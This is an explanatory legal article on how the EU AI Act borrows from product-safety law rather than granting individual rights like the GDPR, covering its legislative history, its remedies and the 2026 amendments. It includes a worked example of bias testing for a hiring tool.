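# Product safety and individual rights in the EU AI Act

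## What are product-safety law, rights-based law and a subjective right?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly to companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. It also applies to firms outside the EU that sell AI systems there or whose systems produce results for use there. Its declared purposes are to make the EU's internal market work better and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the most demanding rules but kept the basic design.

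The Act's design comes from the law on toys, lifts and medical devices. The Act puts duties on the organisations that make and use AI systems, and public inspectors do most of the enforcing. People affected by these systems, such as a job applicant ranked by a program, get few rights of their own, chiefly a right to complain to an authority (Article 85) and a right to an explanation of some decisions (Article 86). EU data protection law often covers the same program, and it gives the applicant a long list of claims and several ways to enforce them. Much of the criticism of the Act is about this difference.

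### Product-safety law: how a toy reaches the shop

A manufacturer who wants to sell a wooden toy train in the EU starts with a list of essential requirements, which the legislator writes in general terms. For example, a toy for children under three must not shed parts small enough to swallow or inhale. The list is now in a 2009 directive. A new regulation will replace that directive on 1 August 2030, according to the testing company Bureau Veritas in *EU Toy Safety Regulation 2025/2509 Published* (2025).

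General terms leave room for argument about how small is too small. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the measurements and test methods. They are specific enough that trampolines, children's chemistry sets and "olfactory board games" each have their own, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). A toy that meets a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements. Under the wording of the new toy regulation in EdLaw's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport*, the presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a toy that meets a flammability standard is not thereby presumed to meet the rules on lead in paint.

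Before the train goes on sale, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which is a check against the requirements. For most toys, the manufacturer does this itself. A "notified body", an outside testing organisation with state approval, has to examine a specimen only in certain cases, mainly where no harmonised standard covers the hazard or the manufacturer has not followed it. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the toy, which may then circulate throughout the EU without any public official having looked at it. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025), consumer organisations worry that shoppers mistake the mark, which is only the manufacturer's own statement, for a certificate of quality.

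The rationale for self-assessment is that the manufacturer knows the product best. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote the EU's 2008 decision on product rules on this point and contrast it with the law on medicines, where a public authority carries out its own assessment before anyone may sell the drug. For toys, market surveillance authorities come in after the manufacturer's assessment. They inspect goods in shops, warehouses and ports, and can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a product. Toys made up 15% of the notifications in the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous consumer goods in 2024, second only to cosmetics at 36%, according to the European Parliament's *Toy safety*. That figure covers what inspectors catch, with or without a valid CE mark, so it does not show how often self-assessment fails.

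Suppose the train breaks and a child chokes on a wheel. The parents can report it, and the authority may act, but the toy-safety rules do not let the parents sue the manufacturer for breaching an essential requirement. For compensation they have to use other laws, mainly product liability and the law of sale, and in some countries the breach of a safety rule will help them win. The EU's general product safety regulation of 2023 provides an exception. It requires a business that recalls a product to offer consumers a remedy, normally a choice between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. This remedy is available only after a recall, which parents cannot start themselves.

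These steps form a template, the New Legislative Framework, which the EU adopted in 2008 and modelled on the "New Approach" of 1985. The European Commission's *New legislative framework* lists thirty laws that follow it, including the AI Act and laws on toy safety, lifts, recreational boats, drones and batteries. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found that much of the wording of the original AI Act proposal came directly from the 2008 decision.

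The Commission evaluated the framework and judged it effective, but named its poor fit with digital products and complex supply chains as the main weakness. A revision, the "European product act", is on the way. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as a package of joint reviews of the framework and of the rules on standards and market surveillance.

### Rights-based law: the GDPR

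The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of information about people. It also puts duties on organisations, which must have a legal ground for using the data, keep it secure and document what they do, but individuals can invoke much more of it themselves. The GDPR calls the person the data is about the "data subject", and it calls the organisation that decides why and how to use the data the "controller".

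Articles 12 to 22 of the GDPR set out what a data subject can demand. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, for example, she may ask for a copy of the data it holds on her (Article 15), and the bank normally has one month to respond, free of charge (Article 12). If the file shows a debt she never had, she may demand a correction (Article 16). Depending on the circumstances, she may also have data erased, restrict their use, transfer them to another provider or object to the processing. Article 22 limits when the bank may decide by computer with no human involved. In the main cases where it may, she can demand that a person review the decision.

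Articles 77 to 82 give her remedies if the bank ignores her. She can complain to the data protection authority (Article 77) and take the authority to court if it tells her nothing about her complaint for three months (Article 78). She can sue the bank directly, whether or not she has complained (Article 79), and ask a non-profit organisation to act for her (Article 80). Article 82 entitles her to compensation for financial and non-financial damage. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a breach alone is not enough for compensation. She must show that she suffered some damage, but it does not have to be serious.

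The GDPR differs from toy-safety law in emphasis. Data protection authorities also inspect companies and can fine them up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and many GDPR cases never involve an individual claim. But the woman at the bank can bring a claim herself without waiting for an authority to investigate.

### Subjective rights, mere duties and fundamental rights

Her claims against the bank are subjective rights. A subjective right is a legal position that a person can invoke in their own name, before an authority or court, against someone who owes them a duty. The term comes from continental legal theory (*subjektives Recht* in German, *droit subjectif* in French). "Subjective" refers to the subject who holds the right, not to opinion. "Objective law", by contrast, is the rules in force whether or not any particular person can invoke them. English-speaking lawyers would mostly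 call a subjective right an enforceable right.

A person who may lodge a complaint with an authority has a right in relation to that authority, but not necessarily in relation to the company they are complaining about. That right may also be limited, because the authority does not necessarily have to give them what they want.

A duty can benefit people without giving them any such position. Human oversight is an example, since both laws contain a version of it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observe that human involvement typically concerns human dignity in data protection law, whereas in the AI Act it serves to reduce risks. Under the GDPR, the woman can call for a human to step in, in the cases that Article 22 covers. Article 14 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to build it so that humans can oversee it. She benefits if the maker does this well, but she cannot invoke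 the article if it doesn't. German public lawyers call this kind of benefit a "reflex" of the rule, and they ask whether each rule is meant to protect identifiable individuals or only the public at large.

In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), a Dutch importer's challenge to a customs duty, the Court of Justice held that individuals can derive rights from clearly defined obligations that the Treaty places on others, even where the text does not expressly grant a right. The word "right" in the AI Act therefore shows where the legislator meant to create one, but a duty may support a claim even where the word is absent.

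The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, binding since December 2009, protects personal data (Article 8), equal treatment (Article 21) and access to an effective remedy in court (Article 47), among other things. Under Article 51, it binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but the article does not mention private companies. The Court of Justice has nonetheless let individuals rely on some Charter rights against private parties, as in *Egenberger* (2018), where a woman without a religious affiliation had applied for a job with a Protestant organisation in Germany. In most disputes with a company, however, a person needs a more specific law that turns the fundamental right into a claim against a specified party, with a deadline and a court to enforce it. The GDPR does this for Article 8. A law can also aim to protect fundamental rights by imposing duties on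 manufacturers, without necessarily giving the people it protects a new claim.

### The AI Act in outline

In a hypothetical case, a software firm develops a tool for ranking job applications, a supermarket chain buys it, and the tool ranks an applicant 400th. Under the Act, as marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the software firm is the provider, the party that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The supermarket chain is the deployer, the party that uses the system under its authority. A bank that builds and runs its own credit-scoring system is both. Importers and distributors have their own duties, and the Act calls all these businesses "operators".

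The applicant is an affected person. Article 2 lists "affected persons that are located in the Union" among those to whom the Act applies, but Article 3 does not define the term, though it defines nearly seventy others. The product-safety template partly explains this omission. A child who needs protection from a toy usually has the toy in hand, whereas the applicant never buys or holds the ranking tool, has no contract with the firm that made it, and may not know that it exists. In the 2021 proposal, "user" meant the supermarket, not the applicant, which was confusing enough that Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had to explain it to their readers.

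An operator's duties depend mostly on the risk the system poses. Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, including manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, scraping the internet for faces to fill a recognition database, and reading emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes and, except in urgent cases, only with prior authorisation. The 2026 amendments added to the prohibitions systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, depending on what the provider intended or failed to prevent.

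High-risk systems are the tier below the bans, and most of the Act's requirements apply to them, including risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. A system can become high-risk in two ways.

Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of those laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need an outside conformity assessment because of risks to health or safety. Software that steers a medical device could qualify. Since the 2026 amendments, a component that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would endanger someone. For machinery, the Commission is to write the AI requirements into the separate machinery regulation.

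Annex III lists areas of use instead of products. The eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Nearly all the situations in which a person might want a right against an AI system fall under this annex, including the use of the ranking tool. But a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming files by type. The provider must then document that conclusion and register the system, but does not need approval to go ahead. A system that profiles people by automatically evaluating them from their personal data cannot be exempted in this way.

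Article 50 adds transparency duties that apply whatever the risk level. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text so that machines can detect them. Deployers must disclose deepfakes.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT or Gemini, in a separate chapter because they are components of many systems and have no single area of use. Their providers must provide technical documentation, information for the companies that build on the model, and a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act places hardly any rules on most other AI, such as spam filters and AI in video games.

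### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

The Act takes effect in stages, and the rules that matter most to the job applicant are not yet among them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including most transparency duties and Articles 85 and 86 |
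| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibitions on sexual imagery; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3) for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | The same high-risk rules for Annex I systems |

Before the amendments, the Annex III date was 2 August 2026 and the Annex I date was 2 August 2027. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment bodies. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

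The change itself went through quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) recounts, and wanted it in place before the old August deadline arrived. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The two presidents signed the regulation on 8 July, it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. (The research service's timeline puts the adoption on 29 May, but the regulation's own text gives the June dates.)

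If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before its date in the table, the Act's rules, except for the prohibitions, apply to its operators only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Private employers have no such deadline, so a supermarket chain that installs its ranking tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could keep using it outside the high-risk rules indefinitely.

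## Why did the EU put fundamental rights into a product-safety law?

The European Commission first approached AI through ethics. In 2018 it set up a 52-member High-Level Expert Group to advise it, and in April 2019 it endorsed the seven requirements in the group's non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. These included human oversight, technical robustness, non-discrimination and accountability. Under accountability, the experts asked for accessible redress when a system treats people unjustly. About two-thirds of the group's members represented industry, according to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. Some members soon said industry pressure had led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its policy recommendations.

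By then legislation was already on its way. Ursula von der Leyen had promised it in her 2019 programme as incoming Commission president, and on 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, which sets out policy options before a formal proposal. In it, the Commission suggested a product-safety procedure, with binding requirements for high-risk AI and a conformity assessment before such a system reached the market. The requirements covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and human oversight, all of which an assessor can check in a system or its paperwork. They did not include redress, although the Commission wrote elsewhere in the White Paper that people harmed by AI should have effective redress in court.

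The public consultation drew 1,215 responses, including 352 from companies and business associations, 406 from individuals and 160 from civil society. Of those who gave a view on enforcement, more than half wanted companies to assess their own systems beforehand and authorities to check afterwards. The European Commission noted that this support came especially from business associations. It did not report how many respondents answered the question, so the majority is weak evidence of what the public wanted.

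In October 2020 the European Parliament sent the Commission a complete draft regulation on AI ethics, which included a right to seek redress for harm caused by high-risk AI in breach of the rules. The Commission replied with its own proposal on 21 April 2021. It said it had taken Parliament's resolution into account, but its proposal did not include the right to redress.

Before settling on that text, the Commission had compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk systems, binding rules for high-risk systems plus voluntary codes for other systems, and binding rules for all AI. The options differed in how much AI they covered and how strictly they regulated it. The Commission's descriptions did not distinguish them by whether affected people should have claims of their own. The Commission chose the fourth option, partly because it kept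 costs down. It estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500. An internal review body, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, rejected the first version of the Commission's assessment in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021.

### The legal basis

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. The Court of Justice said so in 1996, when it advised that the European Community could not join the European Convention on Human Rights without a treaty change. The Charter did not change this, because its Article 51 rules out any new powers. The treaties do give the EU some narrower powers. For example, Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU)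 allows measures against discrimination on certain grounds, but only if every government agrees.

The AI Act rests on two other articles of the same treaty. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly, and approval from a qualified majority of governments is enough to do this. Article 16 lets the EU make rules on the protection of personal data.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2021 proposal bases nearly all of it on Article 114. The Commission argued that some member states were already considering national rules on AI, and that differing rules would split the market and leave companies unsure what applied to them. It concluded that the EU should set common requirements. Article 16 supported only the specific rules on personal data, notably the restrictions on live facial recognition by police.

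A law based on Article 114 must genuinely aim to improve the internal market, and a general wish to regulate is not enough. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising because it did not meet this requirement. But the Court also accepted that when a law does meet it, another aim, such as public health, may be a decisive factor in the law's content. Fundamental rights can therefore shape such a law too.

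This made product safety an attractive model. To rely on Article 114, the drafters had to present AI systems as things that move between countries, and conflicting national rules as an obstacle to that movement. The New Legislative Framework supplied ready-made wording, procedures and inspectors for that kind of law. In *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022), Lilian Edwards, a law professor writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the proposal was constrained by EU constitutional and internal market law and understandably tended to reuse existing structures such as market surveillance authorities.

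Product-safety law was an awkward fit in places. Cserne, Ducato and Živković, in *Commentary to the Commission's proposal for the "AI Act"*, pointed out that many high-risk uses, such as policing, take place outside any market. A police force that builds its own risk-scoring program sells nothing, but the proposal still covered it through the formula "placing on the market, putting into service or use". They feared that this framing would obscure the aim of protecting rights and confuse non-expert readers.

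### Did the treaties rule out individual rights?

The GDPR is an inconclusive counterexample. It rests on Article 16, the treaty article on data protection, and a defender of the AI Act can answer that AI has no equivalent article.

The Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced, rested on the predecessor of Article 114 but still gave people the right to access and correct their data, object to its processing, go to court and seek compensation. In 2003 the Court of Justice considered the directive in a dispute over an Austrian law on disclosing the salaries of highly paid public employees. The dispute had little connection to cross-border trade, but the Court held that a law on this legal basis can be valid even if some situations it covers have no link to free movement.

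The Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, supports the same conclusion. It rests on Article 114 alone, and it lets users contest a platform's decisions, complain to an authority and claim compensation. *The role of Article 114 TFEU in balancing fundamental rights* (2025) argues more broadly that Article 114 has moved from merely easing trade towards building a regulated market whose rules pursue public aims, including fundamental rights.

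The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), its set of amendments to the proposed AI Act, added a chapter of remedies without asking for a different legal basis. The first amendment concerns a reference to the European Central Bank that comes after the citation of Articles 16 and 114, so that citation was left unchanged. The final Act cites the same two articles and contains a right to complain and a right to an explanation.

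Article 114 therefore explains why the Act is a market law. It may also explain why product safety seemed the least risky way to write one, especially for uses in policing and migration, which have little connection to the market. It does not explain the lack of remedies, which was a policy choice.

The Commission made that choice mostly because it expected other laws to meet the need. It described the proposal as a complement to data protection, consumer and equality law, all of which would continue to apply, and it left liability for damage to separate initiatives. Governments understood the plan this way too. Belgium (2021) noted in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, that the Commission was possibly preparing a separate law on AI liability, and supported the idea. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

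The European Commission also wrote in the memorandum that if infringements of fundamental rights still occurred, transparent and traceable systems together with "strong ex post controls" would make effective redress possible. A job applicant who suspects discrimination does have a better chance of redress if the maker of the ranking tool has had to keep logs and document its tests. But the proposal gave the technical file and the logs to authorities, and it did not require employers to tell applicants that they were using such a tool. An applicant would have needed some other law to find out about the evidence and obtain it.

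### The demand for rights

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, raised objections within two months. In their *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, adopted on 18 June 2021, they welcomed the risk-based approach but called the absence of any reference to the affected individual a "blind spot". They wanted companies' duties to follow more directly from the protection of the individual, and they urged the legislators to deal explicitly with the rights and remedies of people subject to AI systems.

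The EDPB and EDPS recommended further changes to the design in their opinion. Outside assessors would check every high-risk system before its release, compliance with data protection law would be a condition of the CE mark, and each AI system would have a single contact point for individuals and companies. The two bodies had an interest of their own, since they also recommended that data protection authorities supervise the Act. But their point about the blind spot does not depend on that interest, because anyone could confirm it by looking for the affected person in the proposal's definitions.

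On 30 November 2021, 114 organisations issued a statement that European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, had drafted with Access Now and eight other organisations. *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) called for two individual rights on which people could base a claim in court: a right not to be subject to AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk or break the Act's rules, and a right to a clear explanation of decisions taken with the help of any system within the Act's scope, whether high-risk or not. The signatories also wanted an effective remedy for individuals and groups, and a procedure through which a complaint from a public interest organisation would trigger an investigation.

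The first of these rights, the right not to be subject to a non-compliant system, would have changed the Act's character the most. Suppose a provider breached the Act by using unsuitable data to train a tool that ranks applicants. A rejected applicant could have relied on that breach directly, and people could have invoked every other technical requirement in the same way. A court would then have had to decide, at one applicant's request, whether a firm's data governance was good enough. Product-safety law leaves such questions to assessors and inspectors.

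In March 2022, Edwards argued that activists and individual complainants had proved as important as regulators in enforcing the GDPR. She considered the AI Act's enforcement structure weaker than the GDPR's, and suggested something like an ombudsman, who could collect complaints from across the EU, spot patterns and help organisations bring joint actions. But she thought major structural change was politically unlikely by then, because the institutions had put so much effort into the text.

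In May 2022 the campaigners turned their demands into seven amendments. By then their earlier statement had 123 signatories. EDRi's *Ensure rights and redress for people impacted by AI systems* (2022) also answered the Commission's argument that existing law was enough. It argued that people would carry a heavy burden of proof under those laws and would often not know that an AI system had been involved. Equality law protects only certain characteristics, and indirect discrimination by a program is hard to prove. The paper also pointed out that the proposal required companies to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot but not when a high-risk system was assessing them.

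EDRi understated the protection existing law offered when it described EU data protection law as limited to personal data and to "solely" automated processing. The law is limited to personal data, but the "solely" automated condition belongs to Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on automated decisions. The rights to access and correct data also apply when a human makes the final decision. Even so, violations remained difficult to discover and prove.

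### The Council's complaint and Parliament's remedies

EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 6 December 2022. Under a heading on provisions "in favour of the affected persons", the cover note to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) makes two short points, one about transparency and one about complaints. Under the first, certain public bodies would have to register their use of high-risk systems, and users of emotion recognition would have to inform the people exposed to it.

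The Council of the European Union put this complaint mechanism in the eleventh paragraph of the article on market surveillance. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act could complain to the market surveillance authority, which would take the complaint into account in its surveillance work and handle it under its own procedures. The Council set no deadline and did not require the authority to answer. It took the mechanism from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which already provides for complaints about products, so a person who complained would have had roughly the same position as a customer reporting a faulty appliance.

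On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a much fuller text, with a new chapter called "Remedies". It had five articles:

- Article 68a let individuals and groups complain about an AI system "relating to" them, in the country where they lived or worked or where the breach took place. The authority had to inform them of the progress and outcome.
- Article 68b let people go to court against an authority's binding decision concerning them. They could also sue if the authority did not handle their complaint or left them without news for three months.
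- Article 68c gave people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affected them. It covered the system's role, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data.
- Article 68d added the Act to the EU directive on representative actions, under which approved organisations can sue businesses on behalf of consumers.
- Article 68e extended the EU's protection of whistleblowers to people who report breaches of the Act.

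The first two articles follow the GDPR so closely that they keep some of its terms and numbering. Article 68b uses the GDPR term "data subject" for the complainant. Article 68a mentions a judicial remedy "pursuant to Article 78", which is the matching provision in the GDPR, whereas Article 78 of the AI proposal was about marine equipment.

The European Parliament adopted less of what the campaigners wanted than the chapter's title suggests. It left out the right not to be subject to a non-compliant system and the remedy against deployers, both of which EDRi had requested. Apart from the right to an explanation, nothing in the chapter gave an individual a claim against the company that made or used the system, and the court remedy was against the authority. The most far-reaching demands had therefore been dropped before Parliament and the governments began to negotiate.

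### What survived the final negotiations

Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiated the final text in "trilogues", closed meetings that began in June 2023 and led to a political agreement that December. At the start of the talks, civil society groups again called on the institutions to put people and fundamental rights first (*EU Trilogues*, 2023). The table compares the main proposals with the final Act.

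| Proposed right or remedy | Civil society, 2021–22 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right not to be subject to a prohibited or non-compliant system | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| Court remedy against the deployer | Yes | No | No | Dropped |
| Complaint to an authority | Yes | Article 63(11) | Article 68a | Article 85, largely in the Council's wording |
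| Court remedy against the authority | Yes | No | Article 68b | Dropped |
| Explanation of a decision | Yes, for all systems within the Act's scope | No | Article 68c, for high-risk systems | Article 86, for most Annex III systems |
| Actions by organisations on people's behalf | Yes | No | Article 68d, through the directive on representative actions | Article 110, through the same directive |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Not among the main demands | No | Article 68e | Article 87 |

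Article 85, on complaints, shows how the bargaining worked. Its heading, "Right to lodge a complaint", is of the kind Parliament wanted, and it opens by preserving other remedies, as Parliament's version did. The rest is the Council's paragraph with small changes. The final text dropped Parliament's requirement that authorities report on progress and outcome, and with it the three-month limit that would have let a complainant take an authority that did not respond to court. But the Council's wording lets any person or organisation complain, whereas Parliament had limited the right to people whom the system concerned.

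Parliament added the right to an explanation, which had no equivalent in the Council's text. The final version is narrower than Parliament's. The deployer must explain the system's role and the "main elements" of the decision, but the text no longer mentions the input data. It also omits an effect on someone's "socio-economic well-being", which Parliament had listed among the grounds for a request. Representative actions remained in the final text too, and the Act's full title includes the directive on them among the laws it amends.

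The negotiators published little about their reasons. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs in which EU legislators explain a law, do not mention the court remedy against authorities. The legislators came closest to an explanation in recital 170, where they wrote that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights and freedoms AI systems adversely affect, and introduced the complaint as an addition to those remedies. The Commission took much the same position in 2021, when it left redress to other laws. The legislators kept that position after two years of objections that those laws were not enough.

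## How does the Act turn a fundamental right into a product requirement?

Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on grounds of sex. An engineer cannot test a program against that sentence, because it specifies no measure or test method. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to work out how the system could harm people's rights, reduce the risk, document the result and, in most cases, check its own work. Articles 8 to 15 contain the requirements. Under Article 8, a system must meet them in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art, so the same requirements mean different things for a hiring tool and a border-control system.

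Suppose the software firm tests its ranking tool before release on 2,000 past job applications to supermarkets, half from men and half from women. The tool shortlists 300 of the men (30%) and 180 of the women (18%), so a woman's chance of being shortlisted is 60% of a man's. The tool is an Annex III system, and the firm plans to launch it in early 2028, when the high-risk rules will apply.

### Risk management: what may remain

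Article 9 requires the firm to run a risk management system for as long as the tool is in use. The firm must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when employers use the tool as intended, and consider foreseeable misuse. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text). A toymaker can ask a doctor how bad a swallowed wheel is, but the software firm has to estimate how bad it is for women to lose a fair chance at a job. Some critics doubt that anyone can treat a right this way.

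The European Commission's *Article 9* currently limits the provider's task to risks it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider of a hiring tool must therefore act if the tool marks down gaps in a CV and more women than men have taken parental leave, but not if store managers pass over women who reach the shortlist.

The firm must first reduce the risk through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and give employers the information they need. Suppose the firm stops the tool from penalising career gaps, and a new test produces shortlisting rates of 27% for men and 22% for women. The remaining gap of five percentage points is part of what the Act calls residual risk. Article 9(5) requires measures such that this risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who decides. Only the provider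 can make that judgement before the sale, since no one else has to see the test results by then.

Article 9 requires the firm to test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, so the firm cannot look at the result and then declare any gap below six points harmless. But the firm chooses the threshold, and the Act requires only that it be appropriate to the tool's purpose. If the threshold is that women's rate must be at least 80% of men's, the tool passes, because 22 is about 81% of 27. At 90%, the tool would fail and the firm would have more work to do.

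### Data: looking for bias

The gap may come from the data. If the supermarket's managers mostly hired men for a decade, a tool trained on their decisions will learn to prefer men. Under *Article 10* of the Act, the firm must examine its data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must also be sufficiently representative and have statistical properties suited to the people on whom employers will use the tool.

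Article 10 does not set a minimum sample size, so the firm has to decide how many applications are enough. In a test with 50 men and 50 women, rates of 30% and 18% would mean 15 men and 9 women, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 1,000 of each, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the same gap.

Comparing men with women is legally fairly simple, because the GDPR does not treat sex as especially sensitive data. Stricter rules apply to ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and a firm that may not record applicants' ethnic origin can hardly find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and the Council inserted in 2026 to replace an earlier paragraph of Article 10, permits providers of high-risk systems to use such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider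 must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The amendment extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cite the example of tools that score applications for public permits. But Article 4a does not require these additional users to look for bias.

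### No permitted gap

Neither Article 9 nor Article 10 sets a numerical limit on the gap between shortlisting rates, though a legislator could have included one. Since 1978, US agencies have used a "four-fifths rule", under which they generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Courts do not treat this rule of thumb as decisive, but it gives employers a number to start from. In the original test, women's shortlisting rate was 60% of men's, well below the 80% threshold.

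The Act doesn't prescribe a measure of fairness either, and this may matter more than the missing number. Suppose recruiters reviewed all 2,000 applications by hand and considered 400 of the men and 240 of the women suitable, including everyone the tool shortlisted.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Suitable, according to recruiters | 400 | 240 |
| Shortlisted by the tool | 300 | 180 |
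| Shortlisted, as a share of all applicants | 30% | 18% |
| Shortlisted, as a share of suitable applicants | 75% | 75% |

The tool has a 12-point gap between men and women across all applicants, but no gap among those the recruiters judged suitable. The firm could choose the second measure and report that the tool treats men and women alike. That would be a fair description if the recruiters had judged well. If they had undervalued women's experience, the measure would hide the bias that the firm was supposed to find. Statisticians can explain what each measure captures, but they cannot use statistics to decide which one an employer owes its applicants.

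The Act's lack of a numerical limit on differences in outcomes is defensible. EU equality law has no fixed percentage for sex discrimination either, because a difference in outcomes can have a legitimate explanation, and a limit that made sense for supermarket jobs could be absurd for selecting airline pilots. A fixed limit would also encourage firms to reduce the gap only until they were just within it. The drawback is that two firms with identical tools can both follow the procedure and reach opposite conclusions about whether the remaining gap is acceptable.

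### Documentation, oversight and accuracy

Article 11 and Annex IV require the firm to produce technical documentation that covers the metrics used, why they are appropriate, the tool's accuracy for particular groups and potentially discriminatory impacts. A firm that preferred the 75% measure would therefore have to explain why. The firm must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities when they ask. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 12 also requires the tool to log events automatically while in use, so that someone can later trace what it did.

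Article 13 requires the employer's instructions for use to state the tool's accuracy, the known circumstances that may create risks to fundamental rights and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. The supermarket chain should therefore find out about the 27% and 22%, but the Act does not require the firm to tell the applicants.

Article 14 requires human oversight, which means a recruiter must be able to understand the tool's limits, disregard its ranking, stop it, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The hiring tool could support this by showing the reasons for each score and making it easy to restore a rejected application. But a recruiter who looks at applications one at a time may find each ranking plausible and never notice that women do worse overall. Oversight would help with this problem only if the tool also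 displayed totals by sex.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For systems that keep learning after their release, it also requires the firm to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible. Such a loop would arise if the firm retrained its tool on the people the supermarket hired from earlier shortlists, because the tool's past selections would then influence its future ones.

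### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Harmonised standards are supposed to make concrete the words "appropriate" and "sufficiently", and others like them, that recur throughout these articles, as they do for toys. Under Article 40, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, systems that meet a standard cited in the Official Journal get the same presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. Standards are voluntary, but a firm that chooses another way to meet the requirements has to persuade the authority without that presumption.

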